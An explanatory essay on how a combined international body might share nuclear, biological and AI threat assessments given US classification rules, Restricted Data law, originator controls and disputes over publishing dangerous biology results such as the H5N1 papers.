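# Sharing nuclear, biological and AI threat assessments in one institution under different secrecy rules

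## The combined body and the three kinds of secret

Governments, scientists and companies all try to judge how likely it is that someone will use a nuclear weapon, a pathogen or an advanced AI system to do great harm, and all rely on material they do not show to outsiders. A combined body would be an international institution that collects and weighs evidence on nuclear, biological and AI risks in one place, then reports its findings to the states and firms that can act on them. No such body exists. Even in the nuclear field, which has had an international agency since 1957, each country is responsible for judging who might attack a facility. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, gives states a method for doing this.

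The argument for working jointly is that AI has begun to affect the other two fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), based on workshops with more than 300 participants, concludes that AI risk is not confined to one domain or type of actor. It recommends that government agencies build trusted channels with AI developers and coordinate across domains. A combined body would apply the same approach internationally. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the project, so the participants were probably not a random sample of opinion.

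Suppose a government asks the combined body whether a small group with modest laboratory skills could now use a new AI model to do something it could not do last year. The firm that trained the model has the test results. Biologists know which steps are hard but would rather not list them in one place. An intelligence service knows from an informant that the group is trying. None of the three can answer the question alone, and there may be none that is free to share its part with the other two.

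### What goes into a threat assessment

A threat assessment is a judgement, with supporting evidence, of who could cause a given harm, how they could do it and how likely it is. In the method the IAEA recommends, a state collects and analyses information on threats and documents the result. It then uses the result to write a statement of the intentions and capabilities of the adversaries a plant or shipment needs protection from. A "design basis threat" is one form of this statement. The state must then keep the statement valid as new threats appear.

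The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula common in national security work: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat means actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the harm that follows. Because the terms multiply, even a highly capable hostile group poses no risk to a target with no weaknesses. Assessors therefore cannot judge how likely a harm is from knowledge of the attackers alone. They also need some information about the defences, and defenders guard that information as closely as any other in the assessment.

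A threat assessment usually combines technical findings, intelligence on actors and company data. Assessors use technical findings to judge what is physically or computationally possible, and intelligence to identify who is attempting it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, describes a routine example of this combination on its *Threat Assessment* page. Its staff review intelligence, stay in contact with police and intelligence agencies, and write a review of the threat environment every 12 months. If significant new information casts doubt on the existing threat statements, they notify the Commission immediately.

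Company data matters most for AI, because private firms build the leading models and know about them before anyone else does. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the US order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The American Bazaar reports that the access is voluntary and that the order also gives agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Firms therefore decide whether their data enters a government assessment, and part of the result is a state secret.

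Some assessments are public. The US intelligence community publishes one every year, most recently on 18 March 2026, according to *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), an announcement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Such a document can state judgements but cannot name the informants behind them, and a reader who doubts a judgement has little to check it against.

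### Three reasons to keep a fact secret

People keep a fact secret because it would help an attacker, because it would reveal a source, or because it has commercial value. The distinction matters because each reason protects a different party and wears off at a different rate. A technique stays dangerous as long as it works and few people have it. An informant stays in danger as long as someone might take revenge. A trade secret is worth little once competitors have caught up. An editor can often remove the source from a report and keep the substance, but that doesn't help when the substance itself is dangerous.

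US classification rules treat the first two kinds of secret, intelligence sources and weapons information, separately. Under Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009, most historically valuable classified records become public automatically after 25 years. Agency heads may exempt specific information on nine grounds, including that its release would reveal an intelligence source, damage a method still in use, or help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. After 50 years, only two standing exemptions remain, for the identity of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, although agencies can propose more in extraordinary cases. Commercial value is not one of the nine grounds. Other laws protect firms' secrets, and the order does not change them.

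The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for the wider problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk created when true information spreads, or could spread, and may either do harm itself or help someone else to do it. The definition excludes harm from falsehoods but includes information that could spread and has not yet, such as a file in a locked cabinet. It covers all three reasons for secrecy. Bostrom lists "enemy hazard", in which an adversary grows stronger by learning something, and "intellectual property hazard", in which a rival firm obtains a company's knowledge and weakens that company's position. Revealing a source's name also fits the definition, because the information is true and causes harm.

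Bostrom also sorted hazards by how the information travels. His examples of a data hazard are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard requires only a general idea, without such detail. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public, because pointing out the most promising ways of doing harm spares an adversary from searching through countless others. This is a problem for any threat assessment, because its purpose is to single out the dangers that deserve most attention. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives a historical case in which US concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Bostrom catalogued harms and expressly did not weigh them against the benefits of information, so calling something an information hazard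 does not settle whether to share it.

A single fact can be secret for more than one reason, and it happens in all three fields.

In an invented nuclear case, an insider reports that a government has got a long-stalled part of its weapons programme to work. Even without technical details, this news helps others who want to build the same weapons. Bostrom observes of nuclear bombs that demonstrating something is possible makes imitation more likely. If only a dozen people knew of the success, the news also helps identify the insider.

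In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, and a journal agreed to let them publish without the genetic sequence, on the ground that no antitoxin existed. Lewis and colleagues quote a later commentary which called it unethical to impede research competitors "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". That does not prove that the researchers had such motives, but an outsider could not have told, because they could have withheld the sequence in the same way for safety or for advantage.

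The benchmarking process in the 2026 order is an example for AI. If an unreleased model's high score for cyber capability became known, a hostile state would learn which model is worth stealing, and rival firms would learn how good the company's upcoming product is. The government and the company each have a reason to keep the score secret, and either one's reason would remain if the other changed its mind.

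### Clearance, need to know and originator control

Those are reasons for secrecy. The rules that put them into practice mostly come down to three devices.

A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with secrets of a certain grade. Need to know is a further finding that the person's work requires a particular item, so even an analyst with the highest clearance has no right to browse. The US order published on GovInfo requires readers to have both, plus a signed nondisclosure agreement.

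Under the US need-to-know rule, the executive branch determines whether a recipient requires the information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". American officials would therefore decide which of a combined body's staff could see American secrets. The order treats an international organisation of governments as a kind of "foreign government", and an agency may share classified information with one where law, directives or the President allow it, or where the agency that produced the information consents. Companies have more limited access, because the order's list of "U.S. entities" includes them only where they serve as part of the country's critical infrastructure. A foreign AI company is neither a "foreign government" nor a "U.S. entity" under the order.

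Originator control is the rule that a recipient may not pass information on without the consent of whoever supplied it. It is not the default within the US government. Since the 2009 order, an agency may forward another agency's material to cleared readers who need it, unless the originator has marked it as requiring permission. The intelligence agencies' marking for this is ORCON. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* lets a recipient share ORCON material inside its own organisation, but requires the originator's advance permission to share it any further. A report that uses ORCON material, "in whole or in part", may go only to people who were entitled to the original, unless the originator agrees to more.

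The same guidance is meant to keep the rule from holding up sharing. Originators must review a request within three days and should generally decide within seven, or within 24 hours if the matter is urgent. They must justify a refusal in writing, and they must separate details of sources and methods from the substance so that the substance can be shared more widely. A recipient who is refused can appeal, ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence. This appeal has no obvious counterpart among sovereign states, because if one member of a combined body refused to let another see its contribution, no higher authority could overrule it.

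Some evidence suggests that originator control restricts sharing substantially. The Intercept's *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018) reproduces a 2006 item from a US National Security Agency newsletter, in which staff reported that avoiding the marking on counterterrorism reports had raised dissemination by 75 percent. Although the agency was describing its own success, and wider circulation does not guarantee better use, this is a large effect for one marking. There is also evidence that people break the rule. In a memorandum, the CIA complained of "occasional failures" by users to clear reports before using them in briefings and other products, and explained that the controls exist chiefly to protect sources and methods. Both findings concern officials in one country under the same law, and it is hard to see why officials without those ties would share more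 readily or follow the rule more closely.

### Who may learn what, and by whose permission?

A combined body would have to work with three sets of secrecy rules. US law treats information on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it. Biological research is open by default, and scientists, journals, funders and governments dispute the exceptions one by one. AI firms keep their training details and model weights as trade secrets. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Governments have also begun to classify some of what they learn by testing the models.

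The body must then decide who may learn what, and who can give permission. It can usually choose something between full disclosure and none. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that an AI laboratory can release a model's weights, the ability to send it prompts, or only a description of what it can do, and can release any of these to the public, to vetted researchers or to named individuals. The options for a nuclear or biological finding are similar.

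People who favour wider sharing argue that health ministries cannot stock a treatment, and firms cannot fix a flaw, for a danger they have not heard of. They also argue that a warning may be wrong. Their best evidence is the botulinum case. When other laboratories finally received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about how far the sequence differed from known types and whether existing antitoxins worked. While the discoverers kept the material to themselves, few others could develop countermeasures or discover that the alarm was overstated.

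People who favour restriction argue first that a leak becomes more likely as the number of readers grows. If each reader has an independent probability *p* of leaking, the chance that at least one of *n* readers leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 10 percent for 100 readers and 63 percent for 1,000. Real readers don't leak independently or with equal probability, and how much each can reach may matter more than how many there are. Breaches can also expose material in bulk. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* cites WikiLeaks' publication of more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents.

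Wasil and colleagues argue that wrongly disclosing information is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because a disclosure cannot be taken back, while withheld information can still be released later. But a state that hears of an outbreak risk six months late cannot recover those six months, and Lewis and colleagues warn that misplaced secrecy can impair both prevention and emergency response. How much weight the asymmetry deserves depends on how soon the harm might come, which a threat assessment is supposed to establish.

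## Nuclear weapons data: secret by law from the moment it exists

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US Congress decided to withhold information about nuclear weapons first and consider releasing it later. A 1954 Act of the same name replaced it. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a history of US secrecy rules, describes the two Acts as the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. An executive order, which a president can rewrite, governs most other US government secrets.

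Physicists had practised this kind of secrecy before any law required it. In 1940, scientists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. The withheld measurement was basic science, which the first draft of the 1946 law would not have restricted. The drafters could not find a workable way to separate science from technology, so the final version covered nearly everything.

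### What counts as Restricted Data

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. "Design" includes both a drawing and the research behind it, according to the statute's definitions on GovInfo. The definition of Restricted Data has no condition about who produced the data.

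Restricted Data is called "born secret" because, unlike an ordinary American secret, it does not need an official to classify it, and the government does not have to own it, control it or have had it produced. If a physicist with no government connection works out something that falls within the definition, the Act immediately bars her from telling anyone who lacks authorisation. Quist adds that, without a clearance, she may not even be allowed to keep her own result.

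The definition, read literally, covers the engineering of every civilian nuclear power station. The Department of Energy, which administers the Act, narrows it by regulation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that basic science, civilian reactors and general accounts of how nuclear material is produced are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs, the vulnerabilities of American weapons and the details of critical production steps are Restricted Data. When new information meets the definition, people must treat it as secret until the department's classification director rules on it. The director considers, among other things, whether experts would find the information obvious, whether it would help another state or a terrorist group, and whether the public would benefit from having it. If there is significant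 doubt about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify the information.

Quist questioned whether an earlier version of that last rule was lawful. He argued that if the Act itself makes the data secret, officials have no power to decide that it is Restricted Data, only a power to release it. So in practice, a new fact is secret from the start, and the department decides afterwards whether it should have been. The regulations may also not last as long as the Act. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) adds conditional expiry dates to a batch of rules, and the department lists the part on nuclear classification among them. If the classification rules lapsed, the Act's broad definition would remain without the presumptions that now soften it.

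### How data leaves the category

Officials can declassify Restricted Data if they find that publishing it would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 Act was stricter and allowed publication only if it would not adversely affect defence and security. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, but Restricted Data is not released automatically after 25 years or at any other date.

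A leak does not declassify Restricted Data, although officials will consider declassifying it if the leak is authoritative enough. Anyone with access to Restricted Data must not confirm, correct or expand on published claims, because a comment could reveal which ones are accurate. An American expert seconded to a combined body would therefore be unable to tell a colleague whether a published account of a weapon was right.

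Data can also move into a less restrictive category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. The Energy and Defense Departments move information there when they agree that it relates mainly to the military use of weapons and that ordinary safeguards for defence secrets will protect it. Military staff can then read it with their normal clearances. However, the Federation of American Scientists article *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* cites an Energy Department official who told an advisory board in 2010 that the category held some of the most sensitive design information.

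At the time, the Act did not allow Formerly Restricted Data to be returned to the Restricted Data category. Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress in 2011 to change this, and a 2013 law did. Aftergood (2012), in *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, expected little immediate effect on the public, which could see neither category. He hoped that officials would eventually empty the Formerly Restricted category by returning its most sensitive contents to Restricted Data, publishing the least sensitive and putting the rest under ordinary classification. Reviewers must search historical records for Formerly Restricted Data before releasing them, so abolishing the category would make declassification faster.

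The Act's definition of Restricted Data also covers intelligence about other countries' nuclear weapons, which complicates work for analysts who need to circulate it. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can agree to remove this intelligence from the Restricted Data category and protect it much like any other national security secret. The Federal Register's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) gives the purpose as easier sharing within the intelligence community. Since 2010, the removed material has been called Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information.

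The category excludes any evaluation of foreign information that relies on American Restricted Data, unless officials specifically agree to move the evaluation into it as well. If an agency learns that a foreign government has bought a piece of equipment, the report of the purchase can circulate among cleared analysts under ordinary rules. But an American weapon designer's opinion on whether the equipment would help build a working bomb may have to stay under the Restricted Data rules, because it draws on knowledge of American bombs.

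The same division affects sharing with other countries. The Act expressly prohibits giving Formerly Restricted Data to another nation without a formal agreement, but it does not require one for foreign nuclear information that officials have transferred out of the Restricted Data category. A combined body would therefore find it easier to obtain information about a suspect foreign programme than American experts' assessment of that information.

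### Who may read it, and which states may receive it

Inside the United States, access to Restricted Data normally requires a background investigation into "character, associations, and loyalty" and a finding that access will not endanger national security. Contractors and licensees must agree in writing to deny access to anyone who has not met these requirements. The Energy Department's full clearance is called "Q". A more limited clearance, "L", was introduced after the 1954 Act to give industry access to less sensitive material. Members of the armed forces can qualify through the Defense Department's own procedures if the department certifies that their duties require the data.

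The Act, as published on GovInfo, bans exchanging Restricted Data with other nations until an international arrangement has established "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against the destructive use of atomic energy. Congress thus wrote the ban as a temporary measure, but it is still in force. Every exception requires the president's authorisation and an "agreement for cooperation", a formal agreement with the recipient that meets conditions set out elsewhere in the Act.

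| What the United States may share | Eligible recipient | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear technology and the production of nuclear material | Another nation | No data on weapon design or fabrication |
| Data for defence planning, training, judging enemies' nuclear capabilities and matching delivery systems | Another nation or a regional defence organisation | The recipient contributes substantially to mutual defence |
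| Data on atomic weapons themselves | Another nation | The same contribution, and the nation has already made substantial progress in developing weapons |
| Data for accounting for weapons and material, verifying a treaty or setting international classification standards | Another nation | The sharing promotes both countries' security |

The main example of sharing weapon data is the Mutual Defence Agreement, which the United States and Britain signed on 3 July 1958, the day after Congress amended the Act to allow such exchanges. Britain had tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, so it could meet the requirement of substantial progress. NATO, a regional defence organisation, receives American nuclear information for purposes such as planning and training under an agreement its members signed in 1964. It handles this information under a special marking, ATOMAL.

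Under its arrangement with NATO, the United States can share such data with a body of many states. But NATO's members are allies with a common defence, as the Act requires. A combined body that included Russia or China could not meet that condition, and a worldwide institution is neither a nation nor a regional defence organisation. The closest fit is the provision on treaty verification and classification standards, which Congress added in 1994, but according to the full text on GovInfo, it lets officials communicate data only to "another nation". Washington could try to reach a separate agreement with each member state, but giving the data to the institution itself would probably require a change in the law.

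Even if American law changed, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, would still apply. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article I, each of them promises not to assist, encourage or induce any state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. The five can still exchange information among themselves, as Washington and London do, but the promise limits what they could put in a document that every member of a combined body would read. The treaty does not define assistance, so governments would have to judge what counts. A conclusion that some country could build a weapon within two years would seem to be permitted, but the design calculations behind it might not be. The IAEA has already faced this difficulty when handling weapon documents.

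Britain has no exact equivalent of Restricted Data, but its Official Secrets Act of 1989 punishes damaging disclosures by officials and government contractors, and a 2001 statute lets ministers prohibit disclosure of uranium enrichment technology. France permanently closes public archives that could help someone design, make, use or locate nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The French rule is unusual in covering both nuclear and biological information. A single rule might be convenient for a combined body, but this one bars access to the archives.

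### When a private person produces the secret

American officials have applied these rules to people outside government since the early years of the Act. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then administered it, asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the late 1960s four companies stopped their gas centrifuge research at the commission's request. Because everyone complied, no court had to decide whether the government could have forced them.

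In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had gathered his material from public sources and from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government sued to stop publication. According to *AI "Born Secret"?*, a legal analysis by Zhang and Henderson published at Princeton, the government argued that although the underlying science was public, the article contained concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren, with some apprehension, issued a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case after others published essentially the same information.

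A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are until a trial, and this case never went to trial. No higher court ruled on whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allows the government to treat a citizen's own work as born secret. The case also left open how far a synthesis must go beyond public sources to become Restricted Data, and what state of mind the Act requires. The Act's criminal provisions apply to people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used to do so. According to Zhang and Henderson, Warren appeared to treat the publisher's "reason to believe" as established once the government had shown that the information could cause harm. Quist counts this as the only lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply, so later officials and publishers have had little else to guide them.

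Morland's case concerned a secret the government already had, whereas a private company invented SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. According to the official notice on GovInfo, the Australian firm Silex Systems had been developing the process since 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001 the Energy Secretary classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data, without identifying them in the notice. Under the department's rules, only the Secretary or the deputy can classify private information in this way, and they must do so in writing and announce the decision publicly, though without details.

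Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called the decision a highly unusual infringement of free speech and the first use of the power in more than twenty years. The public record is evidently incomplete, so the number of earlier uses is uncertain. Global Laser Enrichment's *The Evolution of Laser Enrichment and Formation of GLE*, a company history by the firm now commercialising the process, describes SILEX as the only privately owned technology classified under US law. FAS had to correct a similar claim after the head of the Energy Department's classification office recalled at least one other case, also involving laser separation. A former head of the office remembered a third, from private research on laser fusion in the early 1970s.

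Commercial work on SILEX continued despite the secrecy. Around 2000 the United States and Australia signed an agreement that let them develop it jointly. This is a useful precedent because it shows that two governments and private companies can work on the same Restricted Data. But it required a dedicated agreement between allies for a single technology, and a combined body would need to cover many technologies and include states that are not allies.

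### Could a model's output or weights be Restricted Data?

The Act makes no exception for information produced by machines. Zhang and Henderson argue that if an AI model gave a user instructions for building a nuclear weapon, its output might well be Restricted Data, and its developer might be communicating that data unlawfully. Training the model only on public text would not protect the developer, because Morland had also learned largely from public text. The Act also lets the government seek an injunction against someone who is "about to" violate it, so officials would not have to wait for a leak.

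Zhang and Henderson's argument about weights depends on whether the developer keeps control of the model. A firm that runs a model on its own computers can filter what users receive. If the filter works, perhaps only the blocked outputs are secret. Once a firm has published the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. They therefore suggest that open weights might be born secret if users can retrieve nuclear weapons information from them. They also raise the possibility that only the weights to which that information can be traced would be secret.

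They also think a developer would struggle to claim ignorance. AI companies have said publicly that their models may soon pose nuclear risks, and a court that reasoned as Warren did could treat such a warning as reason to believe that an output would cause harm. This is the least attractive part of the argument. A general warning about future models falls short of knowing that a particular answer is dangerous. If warnings increased a firm's liability, its lawyers would tell it to stop giving them, and threat assessors would lose some of the little information companies now volunteer.

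The constitutional objection is stronger for outputs than for weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that if the US government classified AI research, stopping its publication would be a classic prior restraint, meaning that the government silences speech before it occurs. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher consider this a serious obstacle even though they favour strict controls on AI, which makes their assessment somewhat more credible. They expect the First Amendment to protect text that people produce with a model's help, which suggests that someone who published an article written with a chatbot would have much the same defence as *The Progressive*.

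Mark and Scher expect weaker protection for weights, partly because of *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a 1990s case about encryption software. By their account, the appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Weights look more like the second kind. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the decision does not bind other courts, and the law remains unsettled. Still, if the government used the Act against an AI company, it might have a better chance of blocking a release of weights than of suppressing text a model had written.

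Treating a model's weights as Restricted Data would be difficult in practice. An official can check a paragraph against a classification guide, but nobody can read weights this way. What a model has learned is generally spread across many weights, so it may be impossible to separate a secret part from the rest. If the whole file were Restricted Data, the engineers who trained the model would need clearances to keep working on it, and the firm could lose access to its own product, like Quist's inventor. If the firm had already published the weights, the law would treat the file as secret even though thousands of people had copied it, many of them beyond the reach of American courts.

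Energy Department rules also let officials decline to classify information. In deciding whether new information is Restricted Data, the classification director must consider whether it is so widely known that classifying it would damage the system's credibility. Textbook physics repeated by a model would easily qualify as widely known. The case is harder if a model combines public fragments into something the government already classifies. The SILEX procedure, with its signed decision and public notice, is for new private information. An output that matched an existing secret would be closer to Morland's article, and the government could claim that the information had been secret all along.

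A developer cannot tell without help whether a model's answer is Restricted Data, because the people who know what is classified are not allowed to tell it. Evaluators without clearances can judge only whether the answer looks dangerous. The government can get round this by working with the developer directly, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did with Anthropic on a classifier for nuclear-related conversations. Zhang and Henderson doubt that such informal contacts can serve the smaller developers whose models will reach the same level later, and they want clear thresholds and a regular process for government testing. They also ask whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary users will be able to reconstruct nuclear secrets. Controls on later steps toward building a weapon might then do more good.

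If a model's output can be Restricted Data, the transcript of a combined body's test becomes secret as soon as the model produces nuclear weapons data. American law would then stop the body's foreign evaluators from receiving the transcript, even if the model was theirs and they had written the questions.

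## Biological information: disputes over what is too dangerous to publish

The United States has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for biology. A virologist who discovers something as dangerous as a principle of nuclear weapon design can usually post it online the same day. The government can stop her in only a few situations, mostly when it funded the work or when the information is about to leave the country.

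Openness has been official US policy since 1985, when Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189. Lewis and colleagues quote its main rule, that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, not research that a company keeps to itself. The directive names classification as the way to control a result when national security requires it, so in principle officials must either classify a finding or leave it unrestricted. Germany goes further and guarantees freedom of research in its constitution.

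### Who can hold a result back

Scientists have strong reasons to publish. Funders increasingly require them to put their data in the public domain, and universities seldom give tenure for papers a researcher chose to withhold. A request to withhold a finding therefore usually conflicts with the researcher's career interests.

Several parties have some power to restrict a result, each at a different stage. A funder can refuse a grant or attach conditions to it. A university can review the work before it starts and again before the authors submit it. A journal editor can reject a paper or ask for cuts, but cannot stop the authors from taking it elsewhere. An export-control office can require a licence to send certain technology abroad, which may include a manuscript submitted to a foreign journal.

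Officials who classify information have the strongest power to restrict it, but they rarely use that power in biology. One of the 11 biosecurity experts interviewed for *Anonymous answers*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, said that a researcher on a government contract who discovers a new vulnerability may have to classify it, following a guide. Academics without such a contract have no guide, and the expert thought they struggled to find a safe way to tell anyone who could fix the problem.

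Each of these people acts for a single country, university or journal. Biology has no counterpart to the IAEA, and governments never agreed on an inspection protocol for the treaty that bans biological weapons. The most public attempt to settle a case internationally concerned two papers on bird flu.

### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious in a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government had funded the research, and both papers went to its advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

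H5N1 did not spread reliably from person to person, but it often killed the people it infected. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003. They give the fatality rate as 58 percent, but these figures imply 53 percent. The true rate is probably lower, since doctors are more likely to test people who are severely ill. But the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of only about 2.5 percent.

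In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the papers' general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Lewis and colleagues summarise this as a recommendation not to publish, but the board opposed only full publication. It could only advise, and the journals agreed to wait. The plan also assumed that public-health researchers with a good reason to see the missing details would receive them privately. Nobody had a system for this, and someone would have had to decide which of the world's influenza laboratories qualified.

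At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, participants preferred to delay the papers and publish them in full rather than release a redacted version immediately. Many of them worked on influenza, so they could judge how the data might help surveillance but were perhaps less qualified to judge who might misuse it.

On 30 March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The six members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper as written had read the full text and seen the same evidence as the majority, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to ignorance of the facts.

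The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*, an American journal. European export rules exempt basic scientific research, and he and the government disagreed about whether the exemption covered his work. He applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April, and *Science* published the paper in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientific manuscript needs a licence.

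So a European ministry could have blocked a paper that the Americans had cleared and the WHO meeting had favoured publishing. The same rule would apply to a combined body whenever a biologist in one member state sent a draft assessment to colleagues in another.

The argument continued after publication. Critics said that the scientists had created a new danger, and that published sequences would make it much easier for a malicious person to produce a damaging strain. Defenders replied that surveillance teams needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues describe the dilemma by counting nature as one of the "bad actors". Disclosure helps a human attacker, but secrecy makes the natural virus harder to track. Which risk deserves more weight depends on whether an engineered or a natural outbreak is more likely, and neither side had a good estimate of that.

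### The botulinum sequence

Outsiders tried to restrict what scientists wanted to publish about H5N1, but in the botulinum case of 2013, the discoverers themselves asked to withhold the sequence. They argued that existing antitoxins did not work, which was the claim that most needed checking.

The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the original papers in its 2014 volume and the reassessment that contradicted them in its 2016 volume. Some of that delay was unavoidable because laboratories need time to do the work, but throughout it health agencies had reason to believe there was a poison they could not treat.

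The stakes were also lower than with influenza. Lewis and colleagues judge that the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, since even states had struggled to distribute lethal toxins widely. A few laboratories could have tested the claim at little risk. The H5N1 reviewers at least had the full manuscripts when they argued about secrecy.

### When any one holder can publish

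Both cases involved one or two research groups. If many groups hold the same dangerous result, the decision may pass to whichever of them is least worried. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. The chance that at least one of *n* holders publishes, each with independent probability *p*, follows the same formula as leaks among the readers of a secret report:

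1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 20 laboratories have the result and each independently has a 5 percent chance of publishing it. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. To bring that down to 5 percent, each laboratory's chance of publishing would have to fall to roughly 0.26 percent, about a twentieth of what it was.

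Such a release, unlike a leak, can happen without anyone being careless or disloyal. Each group honestly estimates whether publication would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the good, and the group that overestimates it most is the most likely to publish. The result can therefore become public even if most of the groups holding it opposed publication and the average of their estimates was that it would do more harm than good.

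In 2001, Australian researchers published a paper on mousepox, a relative of smallpox, that raised the fear that someone could modify smallpox to defeat the vaccine. Others may have made the same discovery earlier and kept quiet. Lewis and colleagues mention unpublished stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result. If any of them had found what the Australians found, their restraint would have protected nobody once the paper was out.

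However, the curse does harm only when release is a mistake. The Australian government thought publication was safer, because another laboratory might do similar work without realising what it could create. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting research into smallpox drugs. If they were right, it was fortunate that one group was willing to publish.

The usual remedy is to make holders consult each other before anyone acts. In the example of 20 laboratories, requiring at least two to favour release would cut the chance of release from 64 percent to 26 percent, and requiring three would cut it to about 8 percent. Real laboratories do not decide independently, because they read the same journals and often know each other, so the true chance without such a rule could be well below 64 percent. If they all reasoned identically, it would be 5 percent. Consultation also carries a risk,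 because the holders have to find each other, and asking around about a dangerous result reveals that it exists.

The same arithmetic can also lead to too much secrecy. Suppose 20 states must all approve a warning before it goes out, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one blocks it is 64 percent, even if nearly all want it sent. Originator control gives every contributor a similar veto over its own material. If a combined body required everyone's consent to guard against one reckless publisher, its most cautious member would in effect decide what is published.

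### Selective disclosure and its critics

Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing dangerous information in whatever way gives careful users the greatest advantage over malicious ones, rather than choosing between openness and secrecy. Where possible, they recommend deciding how to do this before the experiment begins. Late attempts at secrecy can backfire, because a public dispute over whether to release information draws attention to its value.

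How much to disclose depends partly on who the adversaries are. A few sophisticated adversaries could probably make an easy discovery without help, so sharing it widely adds little risk. But if the danger comes from many unskilled people, most of them may be unable to make the same discovery alone. Lewis and colleagues also compare a weapon to a puzzle. The hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish, and any piece matters less while many others are missing.

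The argument is persuasive, but applying it requires someone who knows what the adversaries can do and who can see the intelligence, the missing pieces and the proposed publication together. Very few people are in that position, and everyone else must take their word for it.

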